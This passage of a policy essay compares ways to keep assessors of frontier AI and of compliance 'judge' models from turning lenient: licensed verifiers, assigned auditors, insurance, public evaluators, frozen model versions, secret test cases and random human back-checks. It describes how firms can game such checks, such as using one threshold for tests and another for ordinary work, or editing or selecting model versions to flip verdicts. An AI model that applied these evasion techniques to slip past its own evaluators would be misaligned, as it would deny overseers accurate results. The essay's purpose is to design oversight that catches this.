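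California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have gone further than Connecticut in rewarding developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, it would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The Institute objects that under all these schemes developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

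The FRONTIER Act does include a strong penalty for lenient IVOs. An IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified fails to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not applying it. Because nobody has to prove bad faith, an IVO couldn't defend itself by calling its leniency an honest mistake, as rating agencies often could with inflated ratings. The clause might even push IVOs to report every small weakness they find, so that they have a record if something goes wrong.

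The threat works only if somebody discovers that the IVO's verdict was wrong. The bill treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could weigh those very differently. Catastrophes are also rare, so an IVO could clear an inadequate developer for years before any event showed it was wrong. Connecticut's rule is weaker still, because when a verified model causes harm, the state may revoke the verifier's approval only if it finds that the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods or if another ground for revocation applies.

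Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues for letting developers choose their IVO. He expects former AI engineers and insurance specialists to set up IVOs, and expects competition and the risk of losing a licence to keep their work rigorous. He writes that no developer wants an IVO "with a reputation for being slow or incompetent", or one that charges more. That is probably true, but a fast, competent and inexpensive IVO can still be lenient. New York's emissions-testing stations were licensed and charged a fixed price, yet they passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby.

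The small number of clients makes the problem worse. Suppose six developers are large enough to need an IVO, and three IVOs serve two each, with each client providing half of its IVO's income. By the rule used earlier for software vendors, an IVO is better off refusing a one-off false pass only if the chance of exposure is at least 50%. If one IVO served all six, each client would provide a sixth of its income, and the required chance would fall to about 17%. A single IVO would depend less on each client, but developers and the government would have no alternative if it did poor work.

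Fathom, the non-profit behind much of the model legislation, wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many, though Fathom thinks a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes certification as a way for companies to prove that they meet heightened standards. Making the scheme voluntary adds a weakness, because a company that expects to fail need not apply, and one that dislikes its verifier can leave the scheme as well as switch.

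Developers could also shop for a standard before being assessed. Under the FRONTIER Act, each assessor applying for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, which the Commerce Department must judge adequate. In Connecticut, each applicant also proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. This variety may be useful while nobody knows which test is best, but if several definitions are approved, a developer can choose the one that is easiest to meet.

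Two other provisions of the federal bill would help. IVOs would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, so a developer could not hide a bad report from the government as New York employers can withhold an audit. The Department could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But it would not have to order these back-checks, and, unlike Gujarat's reform, the bill does not require a different team to do them.

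The July text makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so an IVO would pay almost nothing for the harm that followed a false pass. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors' explanation of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, does not mention this immunity. There is a respectable argument for the immunity, since few small research organisations could risk a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster, and greater liability for certifiers can backfire, as in the economic model by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston. But it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to leniency.

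Cost is a minor objection for companies of this size. A developer that barely meets the spending test spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even a $20 million assessment would add only about 0.6%. King worries more about who falls outside the rules. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the IVO requirement because it had little revenue.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have stopped states from adding new audit rules for frontier developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs but requires government approval before an advanced model's release. This would let officials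 reject a lenient report if they have the staff to recognise one.

### A central body that assigns assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign an accredited auditor to each audit. Because developers would no longer choose their auditors, they could not look for a more lenient one, and an auditor would no longer need the developer's goodwill to get its next job.

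Pooled funds rest on the same principle. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, an independent non-profit would run a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. Charities could also contribute to the fund. This goes further than a ban on payment by result, such as the FRONTIER Act's ban for compliance auditors, because the fund, rather than the developer, would decide whether to rehire an auditor.

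This option has the best evidence, from the Gujarat trial, though assignment was only one of the changes made there. The trial also covered about 470 plants and used a standard set of measurements, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and few qualified assessors.

A clearinghouse may have few suitable assessors to choose from. Suppose it has accredited twelve organisations and needs one to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If half have recent financial or personal ties to the developer, and only a third of the rest have the right expertise, two candidates remain. The developer can then guess who will come, and the same few people will keep returning. Assignment still helps because the developer can't dismiss them, but choosing at random achieves little with so few candidates. A strict rule on conflicts of interest makes the shortage worse.

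Assigned auditors could also become lazy because they wouldn't have to compete for work. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy dealt with this, but it would be hard for an AI clearinghouse to copy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain very difficult to construct. Two careful, competent teams might therefore disagree about a model, and a bonus for agreement could teach them to give the expected answer.

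The most serious objection to the Federation's plan is that its fees are "opt-in". If a developer can stop paying after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse will depend on its clients just as an auditor does now. If five developers each supplied a fifth of its budget, losing one would force it to cut staff, so its managers would have a reason to assign less demanding auditors. Compulsory fees would remove that pressure, as would a large enough penalty for leaving, such as the loss of major customers who bought only from participating developers.

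Politics could affect a federal body too. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so it prefers accredited private auditors to direct testing by officials. But whoever controls the clearinghouse decides which auditor gets a sensitive case, so an administration that wanted a particular result could influence the assignment without speaking to the auditor.

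Letting the industry control who assigns auditors would be worse. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the task force that oversees the September accord with AI developers may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also assigned auditors, no single developer could pick its own, but developers could still collectively favour lenient ones.

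### The plan to assign credit raters

The United States came close to trying central assignment after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken on ratings of mortgage bonds, CDOs and similar products. The amendment would have created a board, supervised by the SEC and with an investor majority, to choose the agency that gave each product its first rating. The board could have assigned agencies at random or considered their past accuracy. The issuer would still have paid the fee and could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice.

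The amendment would have stopped issuers from choosing the agency they paid, but only for the first rating. An issuer that disliked the assigned agency's rating could have published a higher one beside it, and trusting investors might have looked only at the higher one. Other investors could still have compared the two. Before 2008 an issuer could pick both agencies for a deal, and each had a reason to match the other's leniency.

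Congress removed the assignment system from the final Dodd–Frank Act. Instead, it told the SEC to study the idea and adopt a system if the agency judged one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a round-table discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment rule or formally rejected the plan, so there is no single official reason for the plan's failure. However, the law left the decision to the agency, which had grounds to hesitate because of the objections.

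Critics argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve its methods. The board could instead reward accuracy, but accuracy is hard to measure because defaults on highly rated bonds are rare and may come years after the rating. Investors might also treat an assigned rating as government-approved. This would conflict with the aim of another part of the same Act, which told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules so that investors and banks would rely on them less.

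Each objection has a counterpart in AI. A clearinghouse can't easily measure an auditor's accuracy when the harm the auditor is looking for has never happened, and the public may take an assigned auditor's report as a government guarantee. These objections don't show that letting issuers choose works better, since issuers' choices did not reward accuracy before 2008 either. Congress left the decision to an agency that could avoid a difficult dispute by doing nothing. A law that itself required assignment by a fixed date would not have this weakness.

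### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Before offering cover, an insurer would assess the developer's risks, either with its own staff or through a specialist. It would charge riskier developers more or refuse to insure them. An insurer that wrongly cleared a developer would have to pay victims' claims from its own capital, whereas an independent verification organisation (IVO) that made the same mistake would risk its licence and reputation.

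The developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium. It would prefer the cheapest offer, which tends to come from the insurer that has most underestimated the risk. Banks competing to lend to the same company could end up with over-optimistic estimates in the same way. An insurer that keeps making this mistake eventually loses money, a correction that rating agencies never faced directly, but by then the manager who sold the policy may have collected a bonus and left.

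Insurance would work best for harms that are frequent, visible and moderate in size, because insurers could learn from each year's claims. Many compliance violations don't meet these conditions. Suppose only one in ten of the lender's misleading messages leads to a claim. Even if the premium fully reflects the cost of those claims, the lender bears only a tenth of the harm, so its cheapest decision threshold stays at about 0.53 instead of falling to 0.10.

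At the other extreme, some disasters are too large for any insurer to cover. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of insurance and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million of it. An assessment that costs $5 million and halves the danger would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to require it. A higher compulsory limit would narrow this gap. But insurers can offer only as much cover as their capital supports, and if the government promised to pay the rest, taxpayers would again bear the cost of a false pass.

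Insurers also cannot see which models their clients run, how clients govern them, or whether the safeguards clients describe exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. They therefore can't tell whether the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy cover, or whether companies become careless once insured. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS reports that even then insurers had learned to price the risk but had no means to verify what clients did about it.

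Insurers have been moving away from AI risks. According to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, a US body that writes standard policy terms introduced exclusions for AI in January 2026, and policies that expressly cover AI remain rare. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer such cover to Google Cloud customers. A legal requirement to insure would create demand, but it wouldn't by itself teach insurers what to charge. If they guessed too high, they could keep safe developers out of the market, and if none offered cover, the requirement would amount to a ban.

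Insurers could get better information by requiring independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes insurers and investors as groups that could push for audits of frontier AI. (The AI Underwriting Company helps fund the institute, which Miles Brundage founded.) Having insurers pick the auditor would solve part of the selection problem, since an insurer that has to pay claims has good reason to pick a strict one. Insurance would then supplement independent assessment rather than replace it.

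A law would also need to prevent disguised self-insurance, such as a developer buying cover from its own subsidiary, which would leave the risk with the same shareholders. Even a separate insurer has a reason to be strict only if its own losses depend on whether the assessment is accurate. US life insurers sought out generous private ratings when the rules let them hold less capital as a result.

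### Public evaluators

A government can use its own staff as assessors, pay them from taxes and give them a legal right of access, so they need no repeat business from the firms they assess. The main US candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that has been testing AI models since the Biden administration. In May 2026 it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

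The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026 with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. The evaluators would test models before the companies deployed them, even for internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Apart from the emergency powers, most of these measures would take effect after 18 months.

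Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the government would choose its own evaluators, so a developer could not replace them with more agreeable ones. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, but the letter does not specify who should choose the auditors.

Evidence on public assessment in other fields is mixed. Supervisors approved German banks' lenient risk models, and New York City's enforcement office missed most of the potential breaches that state auditors found, though neither stood to lose fees by being strict. But the European Central Bank's later inspections corrected much that ordinary approval of banks' models had missed. How well public assessment works seems to depend heavily on the time and expertise the government puts into it.

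Compulsory testing can become a formality if the assessor has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would in effect apply only to as many models as CAISI could test in time. If CAISI could test two models in a month and developers submitted five, three could be released untested, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose a busy month to submit its model.

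King notes that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029. He wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's ability to measure AI capabilities while leaving regulation to others. Money would not solve the whole staffing problem, because government evaluators need the same skills as researchers at frontier developers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Even without that incentive, evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may become friendly with them.

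Public evaluators also depend on politicians. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that a presidential order on access to frontier models, issued a month after CAISI's new agreements, gave CAISI no role and instead involved the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The choice may have had good security reasons, but it shows how quickly an administration can move the work to another office. An administration eager for rapid AI progress may want favourable results, and one in a dispute with a developer may want unfavourable ones. A fixed budget, published methods and protection from dismissal would reduce this pressure, though they can't remove it.

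### Payment by users or investors

The people who rely on an assessment could pay for it, as investors once did for credit ratings. They want to know about problems, so an assessor they pay seems to have an incentive to report them.

If users are asked to fund an assessment, each can benefit from it without contributing. Suppose 5,000 borrowers use the consumer lender, and an independent check of its messages would cost £50,000 a year and save each of them £40. If each contributed £10, each would be £30 better off. But a borrower who refuses saves £10 and still benefits if the others pay. If most borrowers reason this way, they won't raise the £50,000 and nobody will do the check, even though it would be worth four times its cost.

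An assessor can reduce this free-riding by showing its results only to subscribers. That leaves everyone else uninformed, and subscribers may pass the results on. Suppose 500 companies would each pay £150 for a report that costs £50,000 to produce. Sales to all of them would bring in £75,000, but if every buyer shared the report with three of the others, only 125 copies would sell and revenue would fall to £18,750. Photocopying may have hurt the early rating agencies in this way.

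Large business customers are better placed than individual borrowers to pay for their own tests. Fortune reports Brundage's suggestion that companies buying AI models may demand audits to make sure that the models work as promised and carry no hidden risks. A bank about to build its customer service on a model has enough at stake to pay for a test. But if 200 banks wanted the same assurance, it would be cheaper for the developer to commission one test and show them all the results than for each bank to commission its own. That would be a sensible way to save money, and it would mean that the developer was again paying for the assessment.

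The interests of a paying user may also differ from those of the public. A bank that buys a sales chatbot wants to know whether it is reliable, but may not mind if it presses customers a little too hard. Having investors pay for credit ratings has not made them consistently more accurate, though investor-paid agencies can help to discipline those paid by issuers.

A compulsory levy on users would overcome free-riding. A law could add a small charge to each loan or each purchase of an AI service and use the money to pay assessors. The scheme would still need a central body to select the assessors, so the levy would change only who finances that body.

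### The options compared

| Option | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who bears the cost of a false pass | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | Developer, from an approved list | Normally the developer | People harmed, and the developer if liable; the verifier may lose its licence | Untested for AI; similar arrangements elsewhere produced leniency |
| Central assignment | Clearinghouse or fund | Developers through common fees, perhaps with charities | People harmed, and the developer if liable; the assessor may lose future work | Strongest, from one randomised trial that changed several things at once |
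| Compulsory insurance | Developer chooses the insurer, which assesses it or chooses an assessor | Developer, through premiums | Insurer up to the policy limit, others beyond it | Weak; mainly argument, with discouraging experience from cyber insurance |
| Public evaluator | Government | Taxpayers, or firms through a levy | People harmed, and the developer if liable | Mixed; results depend on staff and effort |
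| Users or investors | Paying users | Paying users | Users who relied on the verdict, and others harmed | Mixed for credit ratings; little for AI |

Changing who selects the assessor seems more valuable than changing who pays. The small effect of payment in the study of factory inspections is consistent with this, though the study did not isolate the effect of choosing the assessor. A developer that hires its assessor each year can threaten not to rehire it. The developer has much less influence over an assessor that a central body assigns, even if the developer's fees fund the work.

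The options can also be combined to offset each other's weaknesses. A central body could assign auditors, insurers could use the audits to set premiums, and a public evaluator could repeat a sample of them. Congress could do part of this with small changes to the FRONTIER Act that let the Commerce Department assign an IVO to each developer and require a different IVO to carry out the extra assessments. Developers would no longer choose their IVOs, but could keep a right to object to one that has a conflict of interest or lacks relevant expertise.

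The current voluntary arrangements contain none of these protections. Stan reports that the six companies in the White House accord aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Even a conscientious committee would be part of the company whose auditor it is supposed to oversee.

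## Options that change control of the model and the legal weight of its verdict

Assigning assessors achieves little if firms can still tune the judge model. A regulator can instead control the model, and lawmakers can limit the legal weight of a favourable verdict. One prominent proposal would give the verdict more weight if the firm uses the model properly.

### A safe harbour for approved tools

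O'Keefe and Frazier suggest rewarding firms that properly use a compliance model approved by the regulator. Inspectors might visit these firms less often or less intrusively. In an enforcement case, a firm might get a rebuttable presumption that it had complied, so the regulator would have to prove otherwise. Or a statute might treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny these benefits to a firm that gave the model incomplete or misleading information, or that knowingly manipulated it to get a favorable verdict.

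The effects of these rewards multiply if a firm gets several at once. Discovery would have to cost the lender at least £400,000 to deter a misleading campaign worth £20,000. If fewer inspections halve the 5% chance of discovery, that figure rises to £800,000. If the presumption also means that the regulator wins only 60% of its cases, it rises to £1.3 million. Reducing inspections is the riskiest of the three rewards, because inspections are also how a regulator would learn that the approved model is lenient.

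UK tax law already has a simple safe harbour of this kind. Businesses that hire contractors must decide whether each one counts as an employee for tax purposes, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, offers an online questionnaire that gives a verdict. HMRC promises in *ESM11010*, a page of its staff manual, to stand by the result if the information is accurate and the user followed the guidance, but not if someone contrived the arrangements to get a particular outcome. The reward for following the verdict is modest. According to Out-Law's *IR35*, a large business that does so need not notify HMRC of an uncertain tax treatment.

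Firms cannot tune this tool, and HMRC refuses in *Next steps* to approve firms' own systems in advance. But firms supply the tool's answers, and HMRC's *ESM11025* warns that standard contract terms often aim at a particular employment status. The tool is also anonymous and stores no results, so HMRC cannot see whether a business kept changing its answers until it got the verdict it wanted.

An official tool can be wrong too. HMRC's *CEST tool tested against tax cases* reports that the tool's result differed from the tribunal's decision in 2 of 24 cases. A favourable result also does not end every dispute. Computer Weekly covered criticism of HMRC for pursuing a contractor whom the tool had cleared, and HMRC replied that it stands by results only when the information provided was correct.

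### Whether fine-tuning counts as manipulation

Most fine-tuning would probably not count as manipulation under O'Keefe and Frazier's test, which requires the firm to act knowingly. The lender that retrained its model on disputed verdicts added only correct labels, and nobody there noticed that the effective threshold was rising. An engineer who picks the least troublesome of ten equally accurate versions may not realise that it is also the most lenient. If someone did know, the regulator would still have to prove it, which was hard even with rating agencies whose emails investigators could read.

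Under a more workable rule, the regulator would approve one exact version of the model, including its instructions and threshold. Firms could still tune their models, but any change, whatever the motive, would suspend the safe harbour until the regulator had tested the new version.

The regulator would then need to find out what the firm had changed. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get a desired result from a model without noticeably reducing its accuracy. "Hard manipulation" is editing the model's internal numbers directly, while "soft manipulation" is training many defensible versions and keeping the one that gives the desired answer.

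Researchers tested two methods, editing a model and selecting among versions of it, on four standard datasets about credit, income and reoffending. By editing a model, they could reverse the decision on almost any person they chose with hardly any loss of measured accuracy. Selecting among versions could reverse fewer decisions. For 4.6% of people in one dataset and 48.5% in another, at least one version reversed the decision while scoring no more than 1% worse than the best model. Each reversal might need a different version, so a firm might not be able to obtain them all at once. The models used tabular data, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

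An auditor who can only send cases to the finished model will catch neither direct edits to the model nor selection among versions of it. With the training data and code, the auditor can catch direct edits, because rerunning the code produces the unedited model. The auditor will still miss selection, because the code does produce the chosen version. Pre-registration, in which the firm commits in advance to how it will search for a model and choose one, exposes selection. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, plus 11 court rulings, and found no setting that requires pre-registration.

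### A judge owned by the regulator

If the regulator owns or hosts the judge model, firms cannot choose, pay for or tune it. But they still supply the cases it judges, and they can adapt their conduct to whatever it misses.

The Federal Reserve's stress test is the best-known example in finance. Each year the Fed uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result affects how much capital they must hold. In October 2025 it proposed to publish much more about the models, including their equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, according to a staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2025). A supporting statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025) argued that openness would build confidence that the test is fair and let outsiders help improve it.

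Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal. He predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and would temporarily adjust their balance sheets to look safer. He also expected the yearly public comments to push capital requirements only downward, because banks would object to whatever raised them and ignore errors in their own favour. The lender's marketers weakened its model in the same way, by disputing only false alarms.

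Barr calculated that changes to three of the models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. According to the proposal, a change to a fourth model would largely offset this, but he doubted that the offset would last. These are a dissenter's forecasts, and it is too early to check them. The Fed approved the final rules 6 to 1 on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

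Secrecy would protect an official judge model less than it protected the stress test, which banks take once a year. A lender that could submit drafts all day would learn what the model accepts without seeing its internals. A regulator could limit the number of attempts or, better, record every draft and examine those that passed after several cosmetic changes. It could publish the legal standard and its reasons for each verdict but keep the weights and test cases private. That would address some of the fairness concerns, though firms would still have to trust parts of the model they could not inspect.

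### Fixed versions and a record of the alternatives

A firm that runs its own approved model can use a hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents, to prove that it hasn't changed the model. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which covers identity checks and payments, describes something similar for the policy documents that an AI agent used in a financial system. A person had to approve each new document before the agent could use it, and the system recorded the document's version and hash each time. Approval delayed updates, which the designers accepted in exchange for control. For a judge model, the hash would have to cover the weights, instructions, threshold and reference documents.

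Many firms rent their model from a provider and cannot freeze it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how language models screened start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the September 2025 tests, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the route used for the tests. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes.

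Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. A regulator could also approve only models whose weights the firm or a trusted host holds. For rented models, it could rely on contract terms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that UK financial firms must already ensure that the companies they outsource work to disclose important developments and give the regulator access to data.

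Fixing the model's weights prevents the firm from tuning it after approval but doesn't show how the firm arrived at the version it submitted. A log of every variant trained and tested is meant to show that. If the most lenient of ten equally accurate versions clears 31 more messages than the average, a complete log will show the difference. But the firm keeps the log and can leave out inconvenient runs. Leaving them out is less useful if the firm pre-registers its plan. The lender might commit in advance to training ten versions and submitting the one with the lowest weighted error total, counting each false pass as nine false alarms. A version outside that plan would not qualify.

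Chou and colleagues think pre-registration suits one-off analyses better than products under constant revision. For such products, they recommend keeping dated versions of the model, so that an investigator can review a disputed decision using the version that made it. None of these records prevents a firm from choosing a lenient vendor or withholding facts from a strict model.

### Secret tests and a second model

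Records show how a firm built its model, but not how lenient the model is. A regulator can test leniency by sending the model cases whose correct verdicts are already known, as long as the firm can't recognise them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts, ran the same searches and deleted the results. The regulators then saw fewer scam adverts than users elsewhere did.

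A firm that knows the test cases may need to change very few answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues consider a test for unequal treatment with 400 cases, divided equally between two groups, where a firm can hide a disparity of one percentage point by changing two answers. They propose that the regulator make the firm label a much larger set of cases, then use cryptography to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. The firm then has to falsify far more answers to be confident of passing, and the regulator can include cases for which it already has the model's genuine verdict. The regulator doesn't need access to the model's weights.

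The lender might use a strict threshold of 0.10 for tests and a lenient one of 0.53 for ordinary work. The two thresholds give different verdicts on 169 of its 1,000 monthly messages. If the regulator mixed 20 randomly chosen messages that the model had already judged in ordinary use into a test, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one verdict would change. The lender could avoid this only by recognising the old messages and repeating the old verdicts.

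In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They then kept the cases the same but deleted the governing rule, swapped it for another or reversed its meaning. The verdict often stayed the same. One reason is that many cases were easy enough to get right without the rule, so an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that a model ignores rules. To test for that, a regulator would need cases whose outcome depends on the rule's exact wording. If a tuned model still cleared them after the rule had changed, it might have learned what the firm usually approves.

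Running a second, untuned model on the firm's real cases can show how tuning has changed the firm's model. Suppose the lender's model has drifted to a threshold of 0.53, and the regulator runs a copy of the original at 0.10. The two disagree on 169 messages, of which 40 are misleading. A reviewer who read the same number of randomly chosen cleared messages would find about 10 misleading ones. However, the second model would also miss 16 misleading messages, and it would receive the same incomplete facts from the lender.

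Disagreement alone doesn't show that tuning was harmful, since tuning greatly improved the Chinese financial model. *AI Model Validation in Regulated Financial Firms*, a memo from the law firm Cahill, adds that comparisons with a second model become unreliable when a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Running each case several times would reduce that problem for yes-or-no verdicts, but a person would still have to decide which model was right.

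### How many cleared messages to re-check

Random back-checks, the method used in Gujarat, don't depend on any model being right. At its strict threshold, the lender's model clears 773 messages a month, and about 2% of them are misleading. After five years of copying looser rivals, the share in the earlier example was about 5%. A regulator that wants to detect a rise of this size has to choose two error rates. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a rise and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The standard formula gives the number of randomly chosen cleared messages to re-check:

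n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 190

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to the two chosen error rates, and the square roots measure how much the count varies by chance. In a sample of 190, the regulator would expect about 4 misleading messages if the share were still 2%, and 9 or 10 if it had reached 5%. It might conclude that the share had risen if it found 8 or more. Because the count must be a whole number, the chance of detecting the rise is then about 74%, and reaching 80% takes about 230 messages.

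Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 1,400 messages. The lender could supply that many in two months, but somebody would have to read them.

The calculation assumes that the human verdict is always correct. If reviewers instead wrongly label 3% of lawful messages as misleading and miss a fifth of the misleading ones, they will report violations in 4.5% of cleared messages when the true share is 2%, and in 6.9% when it is 5%. An alarm set at 8 violations would then go off more than half the time for a lender that hadn't changed. Even a regulator that knew the reviewers' error rates and reset the alarm would need about 580 messages instead of 190.

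Consistently lenient reviewers would be worse, because they would miss the rise altogether. Cahill warns that people tend to accept a machine's output uncritically, which can turn human review into a formality. The regulator should therefore hide the model's verdicts from reviewers, mix in some blocked messages and known violations, and have two people read each message separately. If the two readers often disagree about what "misleading" means, the regulator has to clarify the standard before it can measure a model against it.

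A legal minimum for outside review would stop a firm or an overstretched regulator from quietly abandoning the checks, as U.S. Bank did when its own tests found too many problems. The minimum should specify a fixed number of messages, not just a percentage, since 1% of the lender's cleared messages is only 8 a month. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) proposes a minimum sample combined with closer scrutiny when results look suspicious. Its only tests of these proposals were simulations that did not model firms' profits, so it offers no evidence about how real firms would respond.

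The controls deal with the four routes to leniency as follows.

| Control | Choosing or paying a lenient assessor | Tuning the model | Supplying misleading cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge owned or hosted by the regulator | Prevents | Prevents | Leaves open |
| Fixed weights, with approval of changes | Leaves open | Prevents after approval | Leaves open |
| Log of every variant | Leaves open | Reveals selection if the log is complete | Leaves open |
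| Secret test cases | Can reveal the leniency | Can reveal it | Leaves open |
| Second, untuned model | Leaves open | Can reveal it | Leaves open |
| Random human back-checks | Can reveal the leniency | Can reveal it | Can reveal it if reviewers gather their own evidence |
| Minimum rate of outside review | Keeps back-checks going | Keeps back-checks going | Depends on reviewers' access to evidence |

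Reviewers who see only the lender's file may not learn that a 0% rate ends after three months. They also need the loan terms, and sometimes access to the customer.

### Liability for false passes

A safe harbour would be an exception to current practice, because firms generally can't escape responsibility by blaming a model. Reed and colleagues describe how an automated system used by the Dutch tax authority flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence. According to Cahill, US securities regulators also apply the same duties whether a person or an AI system does the work.

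If only one false pass in ten is discovered, the lender must pay ten times the harm done by each discovered one for the strict threshold to be its cheapest choice. A regulator could instead use back-checks to estimate the total number of false passes. If 10 out of 190 randomly chosen messages were misleading, the lender probably cleared about 490 misleading messages that year. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 880, so the law might, as a precaution, charge the lender for only 240.

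Penalties can also discourage firms from looking for mistakes. Reed and colleagues observe that careful monitoring creates evidence against the firm, whereas a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. The law could hold the firm responsible whether or not it knew about a problem, then reduce the penalty if the firm found, reported and corrected the problem itself. Compulsory outside checks also help, because a firm gains less from ignorance if someone else will look for its mistakes.

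Making vendors liable is harder. The Dodd–Frank Act removed an exemption that had protected rating agencies from liability for ratings quoted in the documents used to sell bonds. In response, the agencies refused in July 2010 to let issuers quote their ratings. Rules for publicly sold asset-backed bonds required issuers to disclose those ratings, so new sales stalled until SEC staff let issuers leave them out, at first for six months and then indefinitely. Vendors of judge models might also withdraw from the market, or flag almost everything. They would have less reason to do either if they were liable only for particular failures, such as secretly changing an approved version or hiding test results.

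### Reducing what a verdict earns

The same Act told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC was still removing references in 2023. Bank regulators replaced ratings for mortgage bonds and similar products with a formula based on the underlying loans, missed payments and the cushion against losses. For decisions about which bonds a bank may buy, they told banks to judge for themselves whether the issuer could pay.

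A formula gives an issuer no reason to seek a generous rating for regulatory purposes, although it can misjudge unusual bonds. Leaving the judgement to the bank removes the rating agency but lets the bank assess itself. The reform also covered only federal rules, so state insurance regulators continued to use ratings, and life insurers bought more bonds with generous private ratings. In 2020 the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies' bonds qualified for its emergency purchases. Removing ratings from rules reduced their legal weight in some places, but nobody had found a substitute that worked everywhere.

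Lawmakers considering a safe harbour for judge models could avoid part of this problem by keeping the benefit small from the start and capping it, as the output floor does for banks' own models. A lender with an approved model might get fewer routine inspections, but never fewer than the back-checks needed to test the model. A rebuttable presumption could apply to fines but not to refunds, so that a borrower misled by an advert the model had cleared would still get the money back. The conclusive protection from negligence suits is harder to defend, because it would hold even when a back-check had shown that the verdict was wrong.

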